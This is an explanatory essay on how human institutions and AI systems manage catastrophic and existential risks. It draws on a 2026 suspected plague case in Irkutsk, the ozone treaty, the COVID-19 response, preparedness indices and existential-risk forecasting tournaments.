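# Human judgement and AI systems in managing catastrophic and existential risks

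## What managing a catastrophic risk involves, and who could do it

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill or ruin a large share of humanity, whether or not the survivors recover. An existential risk is a possible event that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The most common examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI. Until recently, only people and their institutions could manage these risks. AI systems can now do parts of that work, but people disagree about how much of it they should do and how much control humans should have.

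### Catastrophic and existential risks

A pandemic that killed one person in ten and then ended would be catastrophic but probably not existential, because more than seven billion people would remain and could rebuild. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an engineered virus that would pose an existential risk. It combines long latency, which lets it spread before anyone notices, with very high mortality. In the worst case, it would kill everyone. Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose the chance of anything better, so "existential" is broader than "extinction".

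Some sources define these terms differently. The US Congress, in a statute of December 2022 published on govinfo, limited "existential risk" to human extinction. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at roughly several million deaths, which is less than 0.1% of the people alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that the meaning of "existential catastrophe" is unsettled. Philosophers can define it by how things actually turn out or by what people could expect at the time, and an event might meet only one of these definitions. The wide definitions above are adequate for most practical purposes.

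Ordinary risk management relies on repetition. A road-safety agency counts crashes, finds a cause, changes a rule and counts again. Bostrom argues that this approach fails for existential risks because nobody would be left to try again. Survivors of lesser catastrophes do learn something. Martin Rees, an astronomer and a co-editor of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), calls COVID-19 a wake-up call and thinks the world would have coped far better with more planning. But people had to suffer the pandemic to learn this, and learning the same way from a worse one would involve more harm.

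Past cases are also few or nonexistent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that the data behind numerical estimates can be scarce or unreliable when the event has no precedent. Small yearly risks accumulate, as the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risks* (2017) stresses. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a century, that is about 63% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 10% if it is 0.1%. A century with no catastrophe therefore has a probability of about 37% under the higher estimate and 90% under the lower. Observing one would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 2.5, although the two estimates differ tenfold. Anyone who wants to tell them apart has to rely on models, analogies and near misses.

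Causes can also interact. Chin borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex, tightly coupled system, minor failures can combine into a disaster even though each part seems to work as intended. A small disruption in a highly optimised supply chain, for example, might set off failures in places nobody had linked to it. Kasirzadeh bases an account of AI risk on this idea. She calls the usual picture, of one abrupt event, "decisive", and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who insists that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. In her "accumulative" picture, many smaller disruptions wear down markets, institutions and trust until an otherwise survivable shock causes a collapse. Each picture can be true of different risks, but those risks need to be monitored differently, because an agency that graded incidents one at a time could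 rate every one of them minor and miss their combined effect.

Everyone gains when someone prevents a global catastrophe, including people who paid nothing. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population considers a programme that would protect all countries equally. If it counts only the benefit to its own people, the programme is worth paying for only when the worldwide benefit exceeds a hundred times the cost. Economists call such protection a global public good, and they expect countries to buy too little of it. Rees adds that politicians have little reason to spend on threats that probably won't arrive while they are in office.

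### Five tasks, and one suspected pathogen

Managing a catastrophic risk involves five tasks: estimating the danger, checking claims and plans, deciding, acting together, and correcting errors. These tasks overlap and rarely happen in a neat order. A suspected outbreak in October 2026 involved all five. The evidence so far suggests that it is small, but officials had to treat it as the possible start of something larger.

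According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), an employee of an anti-plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, entered hospital with severe pneumonia on 29 September and died on 2 October. WHO learned of the death from media reports, which suggested that the employee had caught pneumonic plague in the laboratory. This form of plague passes from person to person.

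Estimating the danger meant asking how likely it was that a dangerous pathogen had killed her, and how far it might have spread. Such a pathogen was less likely because pneumonia is common, but more likely because she worked where scientists handle plague. WHO had few other facts, and Qazinform's *Pneumonia of undetermined cause* reports that on 7 October WHO admitted it could not yet carry out a full risk assessment.

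WHO had conflicting claims to work with. Russian authorities told it that they had registered no recent case of plague, that no biosecurity incident had occurred in the laboratory, and that tests on the dead woman and her contacts had found no high-threat pathogen. They had run more than 5,500 tests, according to Business Standard's *Mystery surrounds death of young worker in Russia studying deadly diseases* (2026), but a negative result rules out only the organisms on the test panel. WHO traced reports of a second sick employee to two tabloids, one in Britain and one in Serbia, and Russia denied the reports. Some state-sponsored Russian outlets had withdrawn earlier reports on the case, according to the Associated Press in WSVN's *Official says WHO doesn’t know exactly how a lab worker in Russia died in plague case*. Checking covers plans as well as facts, but WHO could not tell whether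 Russian doctors had monitored the contacts for long enough. The right period depends on the disease, and there was no diagnosis, according to NDTV's *WHO's Latest Russia Update*.

Officials could not wait for all this before deciding what to do. By 6 October the Russian authorities had quarantined about 200 contacts without a confirmed cause. WHO, facing much the same uncertainty, advised against any restriction on travel or trade. Both choices seem defensible, though they look like opposites. Quarantining 200 people for a while does little harm compared with an epidemic, whereas cutting a country off from its neighbours does a great deal, and WHO had found no evidence of continuing transmission.

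Acting together was the hard part. Under the International Health Regulations, the agreement by which countries report health threats to WHO, WHO could ask Russia for information. Russia's reply came four days after the death and left out much of what WHO wanted to know, so WHO asked again. WHO also offered technical help with plague and laboratory safety. Health officials in the United States and Kazakhstan watched from outside. Many parties can be involved even within a single government. The 2022 US statute requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate with sixteen groups of senior officials on the national assessment of global catastrophic risk.

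To correct errors, WHO promised to reassess as information came in, and the early suspicion of plague had already weakened. But it had no basis for declaring the event over. Earlier the same year, in May 2026, WHO received notice of severe respiratory illness aboard a cruise ship, and laboratories identified the Andes hantavirus. WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) counts 13 cases and three deaths. Because doctors knew which virus it was, they could follow every identified contact for 42 days. No further cases appeared, and WHO declared the outbreak contained. In Irkutsk all the contacts stayed free of symptoms, but with no pathogen identified, nobody could say how long they had to stay well before infection could be ruled out.

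### Three arrangements on one scale

Human institutions (governments, scientific bodies, international agencies) have done most of the work of managing catastrophic risks, with a mixed record. AI systems can also act alone, meaning that no person approves a decision before it takes effect. In a third arrangement, called human-AI integration, people and AI systems each contribute to the same decision.

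These three arrangements are points on a scale. Chin describes a wide spectrum between people and AI systems as *sources* of risk, according to how much autonomy the AI has, and a similar ordering works for those who manage risks. An arrangement's place on the scale depends on who proposes an action, who must approve it beforehand, and who can stop it once it is under way. For a quarantine order, the scale might look like this.

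| Who proposes | Who approves beforehand | Who can stop it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologists | A health minister | The minister or a court | Human institutions |
| Software that detects a cluster and drafts the order | A health minister | The minister or a court | Human-AI integration |
| Software | No person | An official who can lift the order | AI acting alone, with a human stop |
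| Software | No person | No person, or none in time | AI acting alone, with no working stop |

The four rows don't cover every combination. For example, officials might draft the order and have an AI system look for flaws in it, which is also integration. The most important difference is between the second row and the third, because the third has no prior approval. A stop button only partly makes up for this, since some of the effects will have happened before anyone presses it.

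An arrangement also applies to a particular decision rather than to a whole organisation. HealthMap, a disease-alert system at Boston Children's Hospital, is an example. The Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) says that its software scans hundreds of thousands of online sources and draws conclusions about where diseases are spreading, and that analysts give feedback that improves the software. On 30 December 2019 it issued the first public alert outside China about the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. PBS (2020) reported that the system generated the alert automatically and graded it 3 out of 5 for seriousness, and that the researchers who ran it took days to see how important it was. The software published the alert on its own, but people had to decide whether to worry about it, and they were slow to do so. Fortune (2020) found the same division of labour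 in the other alert systems of the time, all of which relied on people to look further into each case. The software has had years to improve, so the episode is better evidence of how the work is divided than of what today's systems can do.

It also shows that approval can be a formality. A minister can read one draft order a month, but a minister who receives four hundred a day will sign them unread or ignore them, and either response moves the arrangement down the table even though the rules haven't changed. How far it moves depends on evaluative capacity, which is how much people or institutions can check, understand and judge well in the time they have.

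### What "best" could mean

People who argue about which arrangement is best are often using different criteria. At least five seem to matter: accuracy, speed, robustness to rare errors, reversibility and legitimacy. In the pathogen case, an arrangement could easily do well on some of these and badly on others.

The first consideration is accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that one disease cluster in 10,000 is the start of something dangerous, and that a system flags 99% of the dangerous clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 clusters, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for the one real threat, so any given alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. If the software ordered a quarantine at every alarm, about 99 in 100 quarantines would be needless. If epidemiologists reviewed the alarms first, they could reject most of them. On these numbers,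 combining the software with human review works better than software alone, provided that the epidemiologists have time for a hundred investigations and are good at telling the cases apart. If they are worse at it than the software, they could just as easily reject the real threat.

The need for speed, however, is a reason to let software sound the alarm by itself. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, cases would multiply by about 2.5 in the four days between the death in Irkutsk and the Russian reply. WHO (2026) aims for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours, and waiting for somebody to wake up and approve an alert uses part of that time. But the gain from automatic alerts may be smaller than it looks. When HealthMap's alert went out in 2019, Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York, had already been at work on her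 own for four hours.

A monitor can be accurate on average and still make a rare error that is catastrophic. If one monitor makes a hundred mistakes a year, all false alarms, and another makes ten, one of which is to overlook the next pandemic, the second is far worse despite making fewer errors. Errors are also more dangerous when they are shared. If every health ministry relied on the same AI system, they would all miss any pathogen it missed, whereas ministries that judge separately would at least sometimes make different mistakes. This favours keeping several independent judges, human or AI, even if average accuracy is somewhat lower.

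Reversibility distinguishes between actions more than between arrangements for managing a risk. An agency can withdraw a mistaken alert within the hour and lift a quarantine within the week, but it cannot recover a laboratory's only samples after destroying them. One sensible rule would leave minor, reversible steps to whoever can act fastest and require human approval for the rest, though waiting for approval during an epidemic may itself do irreversible harm.

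Legitimacy is the right to decide, which is separate from the ability to decide well. The residents of a quarantined town can demand reasons from a minister and vote against the government. It is unclear what they could demand of software, however good its forecasts, and this counts in favour of human institutions, or at least of human approval. *Democratising Risk* addresses a related question, the place of democracy in the study of existential risk itself. Bostrom, by contrast, holds that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. On that view, a government that keeps quiet about a dangerous pathogen forfeits some of its claim to handle the matter alone. WHO's position in October 2026 was far from Bostrom's, since it requested the laboratory details and Russia decided how much to send.

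## How human institutions manage these risks, and where they fail

WHO could ask Russia for details of the laboratory in Irkutsk, but it had no power to send anyone to inspect it. Institutions usually divide the work this way. One body assesses a danger, another ranks it against other dangers, a third writes rules, and a government decides what to do in an emergency. Each relies on what the others pass on, so a good warning can be wasted at any handover.

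### The working parts

Expert assessment panels review published research and judge what scientists know. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, scientists review thousands of papers and use agreed terms for probabilities, so that "likely" means at least a 66% chance. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for their governments to disown. However, a full round of reports takes six or seven years.

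National risk registers turn such judgements into priorities. In Britain, which has published one since 2008, departments describe a plausible bad case for each hazard and score how likely and how damaging it would be. Officials compare the scores and tell hospitals, police forces and councils what to plan for. The scores depend heavily on the choice of scenario. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a test of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. The combination has to be less likely, because a suspension can also happen without an invasion. Planners who work from vivid scenarios could make the same mistake and prepare too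 narrowly.

Regulators use applications, test results and inspection reports to decide on licences, rules and penalties. A nuclear regulator has to judge the risk of a meltdown before one happens, so engineers estimate it from the failure rates of parts and from expert judgement. Yudkowsky objects that when experts are asked for a range, they tend to give one that is far too narrow. In one test he cites, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. A test this small is weak evidence, but he also cites a review of thirty-four experiments that overwhelmingly found overconfidence. Forecasting tournaments, which score predictions against events, are one way to find out whose estimates deserve trust.

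Some treaties also require inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects governments' declarations of their nuclear material, sends inspectors to measure it, and reports whether any is missing. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Compliance with it is harder to check because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons.

Declaring an emergency lets a government skip the usual steps. This saves time, but the powers sometimes outlast the emergency. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, notes that the US adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The paper also cites research finding that more people died in natural disasters where governments had used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the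 severity of the disaster. That correlation is hard to interpret, since a government may use more powers because its response is going badly.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They have since tightened the agreement to a near-total ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

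Governments did not wait for scientific certainty before signing the Montreal Protocol. The hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, reported in 1985, had frightened people, but researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused it.

It helped that a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell substitutes. After opposing regulation for years, DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986.

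Free riding, or leaving others to pay, was also less tempting than usual, because American officials expected cuts in CFCs to prevent so many skin cancers that the United States would gain even if it acted alone. The treaty's members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their added costs.

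The Montreal Protocol's first targets were too weak to save the ozone layer. But its members had agreed to review the science regularly, and they could deepen the cuts in chemicals the treaty already covered without negotiating a new one. In 1990 they replaced the target of halving CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

Governments report their own CFC figures, and no inspectorate checks them. But CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, where independent scientists can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted against illegal producers.

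Climate negotiators have had few of these advantages, because greenhouse gases come from nearly every industry and, for most of the period, the substitutes cost more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set modest goals and left out the world's biggest polluters, and negotiations for a stronger agreement broke down in Copenhagen in 2009 (Sekeris, 2015, *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*).

### How the COVID-19 warning went to waste

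Within days of the alerts of 30 December 2019, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, for warning his colleagues. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. WHO's emergency committee then split over whether to declare an international public health emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, which was then the highest alert it could issue.

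The declaration obliged governments to do very little. Most governments in Europe and the Americas spent February watching for infected travellers and brought in broad restrictions only in March. In the United States, the first test kits from the federal public health agency were faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. Those rules are sensible in a normal year because they keep bad tests off the market, but in February 2020 they left officials unable to tell how far the virus had spread.

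It is easy to judge these officials too harshly in hindsight. The swine flu of 2009 had turned out mild, and critics had accused WHO of overreacting. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge for blockages. Of the people told only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those also told that a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no difference. Still, only part of the delay in 2020 can be excused this way, because by 23 January it was public knowledge that China had shut down a city of 11 million people.

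Schumacher, Kyu, Aali and colleagues (2024), in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, estimate that there were 5.89 million excess deaths due to the pandemic in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021. Over the two years, that is about one person in every 500 worldwide.

### Did preparedness rankings predict anything?

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and a great many people in both countries then died of the disease. Researchers have argued about the index ever since.

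The Global Health Security Index did badly in early tests. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between countries' scores and either their speed of detection or their mortality. Other researchers found that better-prepared countries had higher death rates. But Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between score and deaths per head changed over time in the major EU countries and Britain. On a scale from −1 to +1, it was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, which means that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head.

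Part of the problem was that countries with good laboratories find more of their COVID-19 deaths. They also tend to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how correcting for each changes the comparison of death rates 300 days after a country's first case. With reported deaths, a 10% higher preparedness score went with a death rate about 3% higher. After correction for incomplete data, the death rate was 7% lower, and after correction for age as well, it was 10% lower, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

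*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful link across 177 countries between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died, even after adjusting for under-reporting, age and national income. Trust mattered more than preparedness scores, and the paper estimates that infections might have been 40% lower if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, assuming that trust was the cause. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

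The most favourable result for the index comes from *The Global Health Security Index*, a summary of research Boyd, Baker and Wilson published in 2025. They separated islands from other places because an island can close its borders whatever the state of its hospitals. The score did not predict deaths among islands, but elsewhere a higher score predicted fewer deaths, even after they allowed for income and corruption. For a non-island place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer.

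Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, doubt that preparedness itself explains lower mortality. Across 59 countries, those with higher preparedness scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the team compared advanced economies only with each other, and did the same for emerging economies, the link weakened and in most years was no longer significant. Splitting 59 countries in two leaves small groups in which a real effect is easy to miss, so this result doesn't cleanly refute Boyd's team. Jang's team also used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers had updated after the pandemic began.

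Both teams did find a strong association between lower mortality and the part of the index called "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, public confidence and inequality. Along with Bollyky's results on trust, this suggests the index was useful mainly as a measure of how well a country is governed. Laboratories and written plans may help, but the evidence that they saved lives independently of wealth and good government is still weak.

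### Why institutions neglect rare catastrophes

Of the suggested causes of neglect, insensitivity to the number of lives at stake has the best experimental support. Yudkowsky describes a survey in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Similarly, when researchers raised the stated human death rate from contaminated drinking water 600-fold, people offered only four times as much to remove the danger. But these are individuals' answers to hypothetical questions, and institutions can partly correct for the bias with arithmetic. US agencies, for example, multiply the number of lives a regulation would save by a dollar value per life. The bias probably does more harm before this step, when politicians choose which dangers to have analysed.

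People also neglect risks they have never experienced. Research on flood plains, also cited in Yudkowsky's essay, found that residents treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. After engineers built dams and levees, floods became rarer but people took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage went up. This research recorded real behaviour, but neglect may not explain it, because building behind a levee can be a reasonable gamble if the government pays for flood damage. South Korea provides some evidence that experience, conversely, leads to preparation. After an outbreak of the MERS coronavirus killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its rules so that it could approve new tests quickly, as it did for COVID-19 in early 2020.

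The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, includes these two tendencies in a wider account. In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. They have no such chance with rare catastrophes, which Wiener calls "uncommons" risks. He argues that this, rather than the usual appeal to scientific uncertainty, is the best reason to take precautions in advance. His third cause is weak deterrence. A company that risks a global disaster can lose no more than it owns, and after the worst disasters no court would be left to hear a lawsuit. Wiener's case is mainly theoretical. He also warns that careless precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

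Short terms of office, the problem Rees points to, can't be the whole explanation, though they seem an obvious cause. Elected governments agreed to the ozone treaty, and the officials who silenced doctors in Wuhan didn't face elections. Rees's argument is also based more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

Free riding has a stronger theory behind it, and the record of climate negotiations fits. Small groups show something similar. In an experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, smoke seeped into a room where students were waiting. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. If three students had each acted as they would alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Groups of three reported it only 38% of the time, apparently because each person saw the others staying calm. Many governments also watched their neighbours as COVID-19 spread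 in February 2020, although governments have intelligence services and differ from students in other ways.

Institutions can also fail when interest groups capture them. Chemical companies, for example, fought limits on CFCs for years. Cremer and Kemp add that armed forces, technology firms and powerful states create many of the worst hazards and also control much of the surveillance that is supposed to prevent them. The evidence for capture is mostly case histories, which can be damning about a particular company but often leave it unclear whether the lobbying changed the decision.

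None of these causes proves that a particular risk is real. A government that ignores a supposed catastrophe may be right to do so, and Yudkowsky warns against diagnosing an opponent's psychology before checking the facts.

### Who should define and weigh the risks

Cremer and Kemp argue that too narrow a group dominates the study of existential risk. Most of the field's scholars work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a disproportionate share of their funding comes from very rich donors. The field's most influential texts follow what Cremer and Kemp call a techno-utopian approach. On this view, the future could hold vast numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings, and losing that future is the catastrophe to avoid.

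Experts' values affect what they count as a risk and what they recommend. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers not only extinction in a nuclear war but also a future in which humanity lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree, though they admit that better surveys are needed. Bostrom has also described a system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Some people would accept this for safety, others would consider it a catastrophe in itself, and experts have no special authority to choose between these views.

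Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the science of what could kill people from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They also want recommendations to go through citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, and then to require wider public approval. They think this would be fairer. They think it would also be safer, because voters are unlikely to accept a plan that might kill a large share of them. Finally, they expect it to be more accurate, citing theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of individually stronger members.

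The hope that groups will judge more accurately than individuals depends on demanding conditions. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. People's errors also aren't independent when they follow the same news. In the research that Yudkowsky cites, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. Their errors closely tracked what newspapers reported.

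Broad participation can be ill informed, and it is slow. Assemblies partly address the first problem because their members hear evidence before they vote. Slowness is a decisive objection in an emergency, when no assembly could meet in time to rule on a quarantine. But citizens could decide beforehand how much risk to accept and which powers to allow, and officials could then apply those rules within hours. That seems better than asking either group to do everything.

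Researchers also disagree about whether experts or the public worry more about catastrophes. Wiener thinks that experts worry more about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the pattern for familiar dangers. Cremer and Kemp reply, in effect, that the public is often more cautious, citing surveys that show strong support for climate action and little for using nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because climate change and nuclear weapons are constantly in the news, unlike a pathogen that nobody has yet made. If so, public participation would protect well against familiar dangers but less well against the unfamiliar ones that Wiener has in mind.

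### The case for relying on institutions

Institutions are often slow and sometimes badly wrong. The strongest argument for relying on them anyway concerns what people can do after a mistake.

Different governments try different policies. During the pandemic, some countries shut their borders and tried to eliminate the virus, while others tried only to slow it. Schumacher and colleagues found that seven countries and territories, including Taiwan, Japan and New Zealand, had fewer deaths over 2020 and 2021 than expected from past trends. Bulgaria had 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people. Age and geography explain some of that gap, and people in the worst-hit countries suffered badly because policies varied. But governments could at least look abroad for better policies to copy. A single decision-maker for the whole world, human or machine, would have had no other policy to compare with its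 own.

Accountability gives officials a reason to look for problems, because courts can strike down an order, journalists can find out who ignored a warning, and voters can remove the minister responsible. It may also make policies work better, if people are more willing to follow rules from a government they can remove. Bollyky's findings on trust are consistent with this, although they don't establish it.

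Institutions can also change course. The members of the ozone treaty did so repeatedly, and most governments eventually lifted their pandemic restrictions. Even within a chain of command, a person can doubt an alarm, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported American missiles. But Cremer and Kemp give several examples of emergency measures that became permanent. Legislators can guard against this by passing laws that expire unless renewed, though such laws don't help when the first mistake is fatal.

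## Estimating the danger: forecasts by people and by AI systems

Officials who score hazards for a national risk register seldom learn how accurate their estimates were. Tournament forecasters do, because they give probabilities for events that soon either happen or don't. Researchers have used tournaments to find superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

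AI systems now enter the same forecasting contests, and the best of them do about as well as the best people. But nearly all the evidence concerns fairly ordinary events a few months away, and its relevance to forecasting a catastrophe is much less clear.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a country will confirm a case of plague this month and a 10% chance that it will close its borders. The country confirms a case and leaves its borders open. The squared gaps are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, which average 0.05. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecaster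 who gives a 10% chance to something that then happens scores 0.81 on that question.

If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has no reason to report a probability higher or lower than the one she believes.

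### What experts and superforecasters predicted in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, and they answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments and revised their answers.

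The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer that prediction was to their actual answers. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

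| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups were closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. This may be because they thought other people were already paying for work on nuclear risk.

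*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading one another. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, since people who share their evidence should usually end up closer together. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

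Participants gave some more practical reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Feedback from teammates could take more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten the question, and most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, because about 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. The 3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

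Disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the experts, whose figure was still six times higher. The two groups apparently disagreed about what such systems would do, as well as about when people would build them.

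### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate.

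Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The institute found that experts had given a 21.4% probability to the score AI systems later achieved on MATH (competition mathematics), while superforecasters had given it 9.3%. The corresponding figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects), and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Scored as single yes-or-no forecasts, those two probabilities would earn Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

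The experts' better forecasts of AI progress may not be a reason to believe them about AI risk, because they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may simply have expected faster technological progress in every field, which happened to be right about AI and wrong about climate technology. With only a handful of questions in each field, it is hard to tell whether they had real insight into AI.

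Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

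### How an AI system makes a forecast

An AI forecasting system is usually a program that runs several language models in sequence. One of the most successful comes from Cassi, a British start-up. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, retrieves material, and throws out whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then forecast the answer separately. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

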